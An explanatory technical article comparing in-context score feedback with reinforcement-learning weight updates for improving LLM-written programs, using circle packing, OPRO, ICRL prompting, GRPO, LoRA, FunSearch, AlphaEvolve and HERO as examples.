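# Improving language model outputs from a numeric score: feedback in the prompt or updates to the weights

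## How a score from running the output can improve the next one

When a large language model writes a computer program, a machine can run it and measure the result, often as a single number such as its running time, the share of tests it passes, or a mathematical bound. Two lines of research try to use that number to produce better programs.

Evolutionary program search leaves the model unchanged and gives it earlier programs, with their scores, to edit further. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025). Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring programs more likely. Developers already train reasoning models this way on mathematics and code. Since 2025, researchers have also applied both techniques to the same problems with the same models, which lets them study how much each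 contributes.

Both techniques run the same loop. The model generates an output, a computer executes it, and an evaluator checks that the result is valid and returns its scalar score, or reward. The evaluator is a separate program that the model should not be able to alter. Either the prompt or the model's weights then change in response to the score, and the model generates again. A rollout is one complete output that the model has sampled and the evaluator has scored. The incumbent is the best valid program so far.

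### Twenty-six circles in a square

Packing circles into a square has become a standard demonstration of the loop. The task is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the follow-up paper on AlphaEvolve, poses the problem for any number of circles and shows constructions for 21, 26 and 32. An answer is easy to check against a list of inequalities. Agarwal (2026) counts 429 of them in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*: four per circle to keep it inside the square, and one for each of the 325 pairs to keep them apart.

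*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of the radii behaves differently from the area the circles cover. One circle of radius 0.5 covers 78.5% of the square and scores 0.5. Twenty-five circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid cover the same area but score 2.5. Adding a twenty-sixth circle in one of the gaps raises the score to 2.541, and finding this packing doesn't require a computer. The best known packing of 26 circles is irregular and scores 2.635983. Agarwal proved that no such packing can exceed 2.7169, so the record can improve by at most about 3%, and nobody knows whether it is already optimal.

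The model writes a Python program that places the circles, typically by sketching a rough layout and passing it to a numerical optimizer. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) began with a program that scores 0.9598 and allowed each new program about a minute to run. A valid packing scored the sum of its radii. A failure received a small negative score that depended on how far the attempt got: −0.4 if the response contained no edit, −0.3 if the edit reproduced an existing program, −0.2 if the program crashed or timed out, and −0.1 if its circles overlapped or stuck out of the square.

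The rule for what counts as valid can affect the score. Wang and colleagues' evaluator accepted errors of up to a millionth, and their best sum with that tolerance, 2.6359857, is higher than the strict record. They then shrank the circles slightly to remove the violations, which lowered the sum to 2.63598308. Berthold and colleagues found that ordinary optimization software also uses up whatever tolerance the checker allows.

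There is little room left to improve on the best score for the 26-circle puzzle. AlphaEvolve first reached 2.635863, beating the human record of 2.634, and several later systems have all reached 2.63598. Berthold and colleagues found new best packings for this family of puzzles with off-the-shelf solvers and no language model. A tie on the 26 circles is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equally good.

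### What changes between attempts

The simplest method, best-of-N, changes neither the prompt nor the weights. It draws N independent outputs from the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If each output reaches some target with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 25,600 draws, success is almost certain when p is one in a thousand, but the chance is only 2.5% when p is one in a million.

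Any more complex loop has to beat plain sampling at the same budget, and plain sampling can be surprisingly strong. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) drew 25,600 outputs from the open model gpt-oss-120b on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a number theory problem where the aim is to lower an upper bound. The best output reached 0.380906, which beats AlphaEvolve's published 0.380924. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, reached only 0.380965 with the same model and budget, although its prompts grew so long that many responses didn't fit in the context window.

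In best-of-N the score does nothing except pick the winner. To let it influence later attempts, one can change what the model reads or change the model. Write θ for the weights, d for the task description and c for everything else in the prompt. Each new output is a random draw from a probability distribution that θ, d and c determine between them. After a batch of attempts, the two possible updates are:

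- Prompt route: c′ = U(c, attempts, scores), while θ stays fixed.
- Weight route: θ′ = V(θ, attempts, scores), while c can stay fixed.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, set out the contrast in nearly this form.

For the circle-packing problem, the prompt route might add a program, its score of 2.61, and a request to do better to the next prompt. Wang and colleagues' prompt also gives a target of 2.635 and hints, such as that perfect symmetry may not give the best packing. The model's weights stay the same, so the improvement is lost if someone deletes the added text. On the weight route, the prompt can stay the same, and updates to the weights change the probabilities of the tokens. A model that used to write out fixed coordinates may start using an optimizer right away, without an example in the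 prompt. Researchers call this test-time training when the weights are updated during work on the problem to be solved.

Many systems put good earlier programs in the prompt and also train on the scores of the new programs the model writes. If such a system beats best-of-N, the result is only weak evidence that training helped, because the earlier programs may account for most of the gain. A fair test has to switch off one thing at a time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran that test on a GPU kernel, a low-level program for a graphics processor, where the score rises as the running time falls. Every row below had the same sampling budget.

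| Earlier programs in the prompt | Training on the scores | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No (best-of-N) | No | 5,352 |
| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training saved 78 microseconds on its own and 858 when added to reuse, so how much it helps on this task depends on whether the model has a good program to start from. Comparing only the top and bottom rows would credit training with savings that came mostly from reuse. The table gives only the best kernel from each run on one task, and a single lucky program can change that figure, but luck is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the rows with reuse and those without it.

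Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the circles with a small model of 1.5 billion weights. With reuse, the mean best score over three runs was 2.35 after 200 steps with training and 2.03 without it. When every attempt had to start from the original program, training did worse than reuse alone. The best trained run scored 2.52, still below the grid one can draw by hand. Liu and colleagues also keep the surrounding search as it was, and replace only the training step with a written memory.

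### From scores to weight changes

An evaluator is an ordinary program, and there is no usable formula for how a tiny change in one of the model's weights would affect the sum of the radii. Policy gradient methods don't need one. They rely instead on the probability the model assigns to each possible output, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A computer can calculate how that probability changes with the weights. The method samples some outputs, calculates for each one the small change to the weights that would make it more likely, and applies that change in proportion to the output's score. Over many samples, these changes together move the weights toward a higher expected score.

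Raw scores work poorly as multipliers for weight updates. If four packings score between 2.5 and 2.6, the updates strongly raise the probability of all four, and sampling noise hides the difference between them. Subtracting a baseline b from the score fixes this. The step for an output y with score R(y) becomes (R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y), where π(y) is the probability of the output and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a baseline that does not depend on y makes the steps less erratic without changing their expected value.

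The popular method PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with it. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper, and rates each against the rest:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four programs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. Their squares average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing each deviation by 0.3 gives advantages of about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the last program more likely and the other three less likely, including the two that scored higher than the weakest. GRPO also limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and in its original form it penalizes drift from a reference copy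 of the model.

Because of the division, only the relative spacing of the scores affects the advantages. Four packings that score 2.63590, 2.63592, 2.63592 and 2.63598 get exactly the same advantages as the four programs above, though they differ only in the fifth decimal place. This is useful near a record, where all remaining improvements are that small, but GRPO also magnifies any measurement noise in the score just as readily. If a program whose circles overlap, scored at −0.1, replaces the weakest of the four packings, the three valid packings all get about 0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. The update then mainly teaches the model to produce valid packings and gives the record packing practically no edge over the other two.

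A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps the subtraction. In both versions, a group whose outputs all have the same score contributes nothing, because every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick calculate how often this happens when the evaluator returns only right or wrong. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight outputs in a group are wrong about two-thirds of the time. Over the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, they put the share of groups that contribute nothing at 44%. Exact ties are less common when the score is a sum of radii, but a group in which every program crashes still contributes nothing.

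Updating every weight of a large model takes far more memory than running it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only these two matrices, which together are called an adapter. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for it has one 4,096 by 32 matrix and one 32 by 4,096 matrix, which together hold 262,144 numbers, or about 1.6% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter initially leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

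An adapter this small seems to have ample capacity for reinforcement learning. In the experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, even rank-1 adapters matched full training on mathematics problems. The company attributes this to how little information the training supplies. Some 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, at one bit per right-or-wrong verdict, supply 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model of 8 billion weights has 3 million parameters. A score such as a sum of radii carries more than one bit, but still very little information compared with a program of several thousand tokens.

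### What one number leaves out

Suppose a program lays out the circles in a hexagonal pattern, runs an optimizer, trims any overlaps and scores 2.61. The score doesn't show which step limited the packing. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a single output leads GRPO to raise or lower the probability of a good layout, a bad trim and the comments between them together. Their effects separate only over many groups, as choices that tend to appear in better programs become more likely, while the updates to choices that appear equally in good and bad programs roughly cancel out.

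The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes how ordinary training on text gives a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one number at the end of a rollout that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewards for individual reasoning steps. Such rewards require a second trained model to judge the steps, which running a program does not provide.

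A score in the prompt is just as uninformative, but the model can read the program next to it. From what it knows about optimization, the model may guess, perhaps wrongly, that the trimming step is wasteful, and it can act on that guess in its next attempt. A prompt can also include information that isn't in the score, such as an error message or a list of the circles that overlap. If an experiment gives the frozen model the error text but gives the trained model only the score, it compares different amounts of information as well as different methods.

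### A good average or one excellent output

A standard policy gradient raises the average score of the model's outputs. That suits a coding assistant, which usually gets one try per request. Someone who wants a packing record needs only one excellent program and can discard the rest. These goals can conflict. For example, one model might always write programs that score 2.60, below the record, while another fails half the time but writes a record-breaking program once in a thousand tries. The first model has a much higher average, but in 512 draws the second has a 40% chance of breaking the record.

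Yuksekgonul and colleagues build their method on this distinction, with a training objective that favors the highest-scoring answers. They also worry that a model trained to raise its average score will keep to safe answers and stop trying the risky ones that a discovery needs. The choice of goal also affects how to read results. The mean of several runs is a better guide to what a method will do next time than the best run, which shows only what the method achieved once.

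### How far an improvement carries

"The model got better at packing circles" could mean three different things, each of which needs its own test. It could mean that the model's next attempts at the 26-circle problem will score higher, that it now does better on unseen problems of the same kind, such as 27 circles, or that it has improved at other kinds of task, such as writing GPU kernels.

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained an adapter on 311 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, then tested on 100 held-out MBPP problems and a separate benchmark, HumanEval. One of their methods reused the model's own rollouts as extra training data. Over six rounds, its pass rate on the training problems rose from 59% to 70%. On the held-out MBPP problems it ended at 63.2%, compared with 63.4% before training, and on HumanEval it fell from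 79.6% to 77.4%. Plain GRPO reached 81.6% on HumanEval but returned to 79.6% one round later. Each method was run only once, so differences of a point or two mean little, and the safest reading is that a large gain on the training problems did not carry over to other problems. HumanEval also consists of short Python problems, so the experiment did not test a truly different kind of task.

Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained the small model on the circles for 150 steps, froze it, and tested it on other mathematical construction problems, where it did better on average than the untrained model. A control experiment on one of these problems suggests that the model had learned more than how to write its edits in the required format, since training that rewarded only well-formed edits brought no gain there.

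The same questions apply to the text that the prompt route accumulates. A stored program for packing 26 circles is an excellent starting point for 26 circles and probably a decent one for 27, but it is useless for a GPU kernel unless someone draws a more general lesson from it. Stored text affects only the prompts that include it, while an adapter affects every prompt until someone removes it. Training an adapter on one set of Python problems can therefore lower the score on another.

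## Putting past attempts and their scores in the prompt

The simplest way to use scores in the prompt is to show a frozen model its earlier attempts with their scores and ask for a better one. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) named this method Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO) in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, and used it mainly to search for instructions that make a language model better at a task. Users already knew that adding "Let's think step by step" raises accuracy on mathematics problems, and OPRO searches for wordings that raise it further.

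### A list of scored solutions

Each OPRO prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best. Three sample problems follow the list, then a request for a new instruction that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible. The model responds to the same prompt eight times. A second model, the scorer, then uses each new instruction on a small set of training problems, and the instruction's score is the percentage solved. New instructions that rank in the top 20 join the list for the next step. A run lasts up to 200 steps.

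On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 34.0% of the test problems without an instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step". With OPRO's best instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", it solved 80.2%. Yang and colleagues chose which OPRO instructions to report by their test accuracy, which slightly inflates OPRO's score, but with 1,319 test problems this is unlikely to explain most of the eight-point gain. The same instruction also beat "Let's think step by step" by more than nine points on each of two other sets of math problems.

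To test whether the history helped, "Large Language Models as Optimizers" generated 50 instructions at once, with only the starting instruction and its score in the prompt. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction, which solved 60.8% of the test problems. With a growing list of past instructions and their scores in the prompt, OPRO found one that solved 76.3% in about the same number of attempts.

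Besides appearing in this prompt, the scores determine which instructions it includes and in what order. Putting the best instruction last worked better than putting it first or shuffling the list. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because language models tend to write text similar to the end of the prompt. Removing the printed scores made the results worse, even though the instructions were still listed in order of quality. Some later searches don't show the model the scores at all.

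OPRO was less successful on numerical problems. On the traveling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, GPT-4 found the shortest route in all five tests with 10 cities but in none with 50. Its 50-city routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest, compared with 9.8% for a simple rule that adds one city at a time. The two weaker models produced 50-city routes more than twice as long as the shortest.

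### Small models and slot machines

The choice of model matters on language tasks too. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr (2024) reran the GSM8K search with five models, using each model both to write the instructions and to score them. Google's Gemini-Pro improved from 71.3% with "Let's think step by step" to 76.9% with OPRO's instruction. Three of the four open models did worse with OPRO: Mistral 7B fell from 37.5% to 32.1%, Llama 2 13B from 32.8% to 31.2%, and Llama 2 70B from 39.4% to 28.0%.

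The exception was the smallest Llama, which rose from 24.3% to 29.8% with the instruction "The correlation is present". That phrase has nothing to do with word problems, and the 70B model ended up with it too, so the gain looks more like luck than skill. Since each model both proposed and scored the instructions, the experiment can't fully separate poor proposals from unreliable scoring. All these models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about small models today.

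Even a capable model may use scores badly if it settles too early on something that looks good. Researchers study this with multi-armed bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and has to balance trying uncertain options against repeating the best one so far. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. In a 500-round test with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button and never returned to it in more than 60% of runs.

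Only one of the many setups tested worked reliably. It used GPT-4, a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning, and a table of each button's average payout in place of the raw history. In 3% of runs, this setup never pressed the best button in the second half of the game. With the raw history in place of the table, that rose to 12%. Averages are easy to compute for five buttons, but they have no obvious equivalent for a thousand different programs.

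Newer models do better, at least on easy versions of the task. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on three options with fixed payouts and gave them each option's average. When the options were named with random strings, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did about as well as a standard bandit algorithm. But when the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B lost 71% to 90% of the reward it could have lost, compared with about 15% under neutral names. Gemini lost at most 27%.

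Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more when the payouts were −25, −50 and −75 than when they were 75, 50 and 25, although the gaps between payouts were the same. Adding a constant to every score can therefore change a model's behavior when the scores are in the prompt, whereas it would make no difference to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average.

Models also have trouble learning from failures in the prompt. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), models sorted customer queries and other short texts into categories, and the prompt recorded whether each answer was right. The models didn't learn effectively when the prompt kept all past answers. Keeping only the correct ones, and showing a random selection of them each time, raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 6.2% to 72.2% on banking queries with 77 possible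 categories.

### Explore, exploit or let the model choose

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) prompting. It stores every attempt, successful or not, with its rewards in a buffer and puts as much of the buffer as fits into the next prompt. The prompt also contains the task and an instruction to explore or exploit. The explore instruction asks for an answer completely different from all earlier ones, and the exploit instruction asks for one that earns a higher reward. The "preset" version alternates between the two, while in the "autonomous" version the model reads both and picks one.

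The following prompt, condensed from one of their examples, is for the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24.

```
Attempt 1
  10 - 4 = 6     remaining: 6, 9, 13     Reward: 3
  13 - 6 = 7     remaining: 7, 9         Reward: 0
  9 * 7 = 63     remaining: 63           Reward: 0

Attempt 2
  9 + 10 = 19    remaining: 4, 13, 19    Reward: 3
  19 - 13 = 6    remaining: 4, 6         Reward: 3
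  6 + 4 = 10     remaining: 10           Reward: 0

Instruction (one of these)
  Explore: give an answer unlike every attempt above.
  Exploit: use the attempts above to earn a higher reward.

Task
  Make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once.
```

Each step in this task has its own reward, so the model gets more information than it would from a single score. The rewards show that the second attempt went wrong at the step where the model added the remaining 4 and 6 instead of multiplying them.

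### Four kinds of task

Song and colleagues compared ICRL prompting with best-of-N and with two methods that rely on written feedback. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own answer and revises it. In Reflexion, it uses the reward to write a short reflection on each attempt and reads these reflections before trying again.

In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 had 50 trials at each of 100 puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved if any trial succeeded. The preset version solved 90% and the autonomous version 84%. Best-of-N solved 49%, Self-Refine 47% and Reflexion 44%.

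Best-of-N did surprisingly badly here, solving only 49% of the puzzles with 50 tries at each. A single attempt solved 6%, and if every puzzle had that chance of being solved on each try, 50 independent tries would solve about 95% of them. The gap implies that GPT-4.1 almost never solves about half the puzzles when it starts afresh each time, presumably because it keeps making the same mistakes. Listing those mistakes in the prompt can help it avoid repeating them.

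GPT-4.1 also supplied the rewards, by judging after each step whether it was still possible to reach 24. A separate program checked the final answers, but its results were never included in the prompt. The scoring calls gave ICRL prompting computation that best-of-N did not have, which may explain some of the gain. It can't explain all of it, since Reflexion used the same rewards and solved fewer than half the puzzles.

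The creative writing task asked for four paragraphs that form a coherent passage, each ending with a given, unrelated sentence. GPT-4.1 again scored its own work from 1 to 10. An automated judge, AlpacaEval 2, then compared the texts in pairs. ICRL prompting won 59% of comparisons with Reflexion, 86% with Self-Refine, 94% with best-of-N and 78% with a single draft written after lengthy reasoning. Best-of-N had 50 drafts to choose from but did worse against ICRL prompting than the single draft did, which suggests that the model's own scores predicted the judge's choices poorly. The judge is itself a language model, so the win rates don't directly measure what human readers would prefer.

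ScienceWorld is a cleaner test because its rewards come from the environment. The model types commands to carry out simple science experiments in a simulated building and earns up to 100 points for completing subgoals. Song and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini on 30 tasks and averaged its best score on each task. The two versions of ICRL prompting scored 88 and 87, compared with 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for best-of-N and 74 for Reflexion. Because ICRL prompts keep growing, they also compared the methods at equal spending, and ICRL prompting still scored highest.

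They also tested open models on AIME and HMMT, two difficult high school mathematics competitions. A separate reward model scored the answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and competition | No feedback | Self-Refine | Reflexion | ICRL prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
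| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Phi-4, HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4, AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

ICRL prompting won four of the eight comparisons, tied for first in three and lost one to Self-Refine. Most of the scores are multiples of 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30, so its loss on AIME and its narrow win there with plain Qwen3-32B were each by a single problem. The clear wins were on HMMT with plain Qwen3-32B and on both competitions with Llama 4 Maverick. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering, the advantage over the best rival disappeared. Self-Refine also did slightly better on creative writing with Phi-4, with a 52% win rate.

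### Does the model use the number?

A long list of past attempts could help even if the model ignored the rewards. It might avoid repeating itself, or borrow good ideas that it recognizes without any score. Song and colleagues tested this on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld by changing one part of the method at a time:

- Setting every reward to zero led to worse results.
- Keeping only the three most recent attempts also led to worse results.
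- Asking only for something different each time, without rewards, did much worse than the full method, even when they counted the best answer so far.
- Always giving the exploit instruction, with rewards, did about as well as the full method.

The exploration test shows that variety alone doesn't produce the gains. The last result suggests that alternating between the two instructions isn't essential. The zero-reward test is harder to interpret because a zero still conveys information. In the Game of 24, it marks a promising step as a dead end, so a model that relies on that score may abandon a good idea. Deleting or shuffling the rewards would separate the harm caused by false rewards from the effect of losing accurate ones.

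Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran those tests in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts at ScienceWorld tasks and at programming problems from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. For the programming problems, the reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The prompt included either the true rewards, rewards flipped so that the best attempts looked worst, random rewards, or no rewards. In all four cases the model did clearly better than when it started afresh each time. True rewards had no statistically significant advantage over random rewards or no rewards on any of the three benchmarks.

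With 40 tasks per benchmark, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. On the extended HumanEval, for example, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.037 higher with true rewards than with no rewards, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.056 to 0.130.

Kwon and colleagues measured copying by showing the model a list of ten of its own programs and checking how often it wrote one of them again. Without the list, 16% of its new programs matched one of the ten. With the list, 34% matched when no rewards were shown and 31% matched when the true rewards were shown. Labeling all ten as complete failures only reduced the share to about 27%, and telling the model to try something different had almost no effect.

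With rewards in the prompt, the model copied the best program slightly more often and the worst slightly less. Including the worst program in the prompt made the model much more likely to write it again. Compared with a list without rewards, true rewards weakened this effect by about 13%, and a false top score for that program strengthened it by about 14%. Position mattered more than rewards. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised the share of exact copies from 3.0% to 13.2%, which fits OPRO's finding that the best solution should come last.

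Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, attribute a larger role to the numeric score. They showed five open models eight scored outputs and measured how much more likely each output became. On GSM8K and the reading benchmark DROP, higher-scoring outputs gained more, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. The correlation vanished when they shuffled the scores. They also trained the models for one policy gradient step on the same outputs, and the probabilities shifted in a broadly similar direction to the shift from prompting.

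These results are compatible with those of Kwon and colleagues. A rank correlation shows that better outputs gain more than worse ones, but not how much more, so the score can have a consistent effect that is still much smaller than the effect of showing the output. Kaneko and Baldwin also listed the outputs from worst to best, so part of the correlation may come from their position in the list.

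The reward probably also matters more when the model can't judge an attempt without it. In Monea and colleagues' experiments, removing or inverting the rewards eliminated nearly all the improvement. A wrong category for a banking query can look as plausible as the right one, especially with 77 to choose from, whereas a model can often spot a bad program by reading it. Kwon and colleagues tested no model with more than 100 billion weights, and larger models may make better use of the numbers.

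### Is this reinforcement learning?

Song and colleagues argue that this process is reinforcement learning because results improve as experience accumulates and get worse when the experience is cut short or the reward is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI agents, accepts this view and concludes that the model performs "the essence of reinforcement learning". Kwon and colleagues disagree, arguing that the model mostly imitates what the prompt shows it, as it would with any examples, and that the reward only slightly affects which example it follows.

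Song and colleagues also addressed the objection that the model may only be searching for an answer it already knows from training. They took 30 research papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended, gave the model only the titles, and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. ICRL prompting kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

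The model could not have memorized these abstracts, and the best-of-N result, which came from five times as many tries, rules out lucky guessing. The extra overlap most likely comes from the reward, which reveals a little about the hidden text each time. By comparing drafts, the model can work out which phrases to keep. But this measure doesn't penalize extra words, so a longer abstract stuffed with likely terms can score higher without being more accurate. Song and colleagues also didn't repeat the test without the rewards, which would have shown how much of the rise came from longer or more varied drafts.

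Neither the abstracts nor the zero-reward test rules out imitation. A model that used the scores only to choose its best draft, then copied that draft with a few phrases changed, would improve steadily on the abstracts and do worse if every score were zero. Imitation is even harder to rule out on the self-scored tasks, because the reward there is the model's own judgment from a separate call and contains no outside information.

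For someone trying to improve a program, what drives the gains matters more than the label. If the gains come mostly from the model imitating the attempts in the prompt, choosing which attempts to show will usually matter more than including their scores. In Kwon and colleagues' programming tests, a prompt with the highest-scoring attempts worked better than one with the lowest-scoring attempts.

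## Using the score only to choose which program to keep

The best-known program searches use the score mainly to choose which earlier attempts to include in the model's prompt. They store scored programs in an archive, pick a few of the better ones as parents, and prompt the model to write a new version. An ordinary program manages the archive, so the score can guide the search even if it never appears in the prompt.

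### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this loop well known. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied it to the cap set problem. The goal is to choose as many points as possible from an n-dimensional grid, three positions wide in every direction, with no three on a line. The researchers wrote most of the program, which adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that doesn't form a line with two already chosen. The model writes only the short function that sets the priorities.

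Each prompt contains two earlier functions, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the better one last. The prompt ends with the first line of `priority_v2`, which the model completes. The prompt doesn't include the numeric scores, so the model can guess from the names that v1 improves on v0, but not by how much.

FunSearch uses the scores to manage its archive of programs, which it divides into separate populations called islands. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. To pick parents within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every test input and draws group i with a probability proportional to exp(s_i / T). Here s_i is the group's score, and a lower temperature T favors high scores more strongly. If three groups score 500, 502 and 504 and T is 2, their chances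 are 9%, 24% and 67%. Lower-scoring programs can still be picked, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on one idea.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, but only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports in its supplement a test on a related problem with parts of the method switched off. Each version was run five times, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run. The full method found a complete solution in two runs, and a version with one parent per prompt found it in one. No run succeeded in the version with a single island or in the version where the model saw only the original prompt, which amounts to best-of-N.

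Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one. But the version without evolution also did clearly worse on average, so feeding good programs back into the prompt helped a great deal. The team also replaced the language model with random changes to the code, which can't benefit from anything in the prompt. These did worse than the model but better than the team had expected.

### AlphaEvolve

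FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. The model writes each edit as a pair of text blocks, one to find in the current program and one to replace it. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

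AlphaEvolve's prompts do include the scores next to the programs, and can also include a program's output or background reading. AlphaEvolve's better results don't show that including the scores helped, because the two systems also differ in their models, the size of the programs and much else.

On many of the mathematical problems, progress also carried over from one program to the next without going through the model. Each new program received the best construction found so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. A program's high score could therefore come from a good starting point rather than a clever idea.

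### Can a model learn what to change from past scores?

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination*, go further than FunSearch by keeping the score out of the prompt entirely. They argue that past scores often don't show what the model should change next.

Suppose a circle-packing program scores 2.58, and a revision with a new layout and a looser tolerance scores 2.61. The new layout may have raised the score by 0.05 while the looser tolerance lowered it by 0.02, or the layout may have had no effect and the tolerance raised the score by 0.03. Both explanations fit the two scores, but they imply opposite changes to the tolerance. More attempts would rule out some explanations, but a program has many parts that affect one another, and each attempt adds only one number.

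Fu and colleagues prove an extreme version of this claim. They assume that every program has a hidden quality, and that some unknown function turns this quality into the score. If that function can be anything, a finite history fixes its value only at the qualities already tried. The history therefore can't show which of two new programs is better when their qualities are different and untried, because functions that fit the whole history can rank the two programs in either order.

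The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that scores are arbitrary. As Fu and colleagues point out, the result fails if similar qualities must have similar scores. Real scores often change gradually, and a model that knows something about optimization can tell a plausible explanation from a silly one. Their own method also edits the best program rather than the worst, and there would be no reason to do that if scores were arbitrary.

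They also tested the claim by removing the scored examples from OpenEvolve's prompts. They report that performance hardly changed, but give no figures. This need not conflict with the kernel experiment by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, where reusing earlier programs cut the running time by more than half, because the model may benefit much more from the program it is editing than from the other examples in the prompt. The test also doesn't show that false scores are harmless, since Song and colleagues got worse results when they set every reward to zero.

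### One bad edit can sink two good ones

Fu and colleagues' method, HERO, shows the model only the task and the incumbent. The model proposes several edits, each to a different part of the code, so that HERO can apply any combination of them in any order. HERO tries each edit alone and discards those that make the program crash. It then runs combinations of the rest, and the highest-scoring program becomes the next incumbent.

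Suppose the model proposes three edits, A, B and C, that change the score by +3, +2 and −6, and that their effects add up.

| Edits applied | Change in score |
|---|---|
| A | +3 |
| B | +2 |
| C | −6 |
| A and B | +5 |
| A and C | −3 |
| B and C | −4 |
| A, B and C | −1 |

A search that accepts or rejects all three edits together measures a 1-point drop in the score and discards all three, including the two good ones, A and B. HERO keeps A and B, which raises the score by 5 points. Fu and colleagues call the loss of good edits in a rejected bundle the weakest-link effect.

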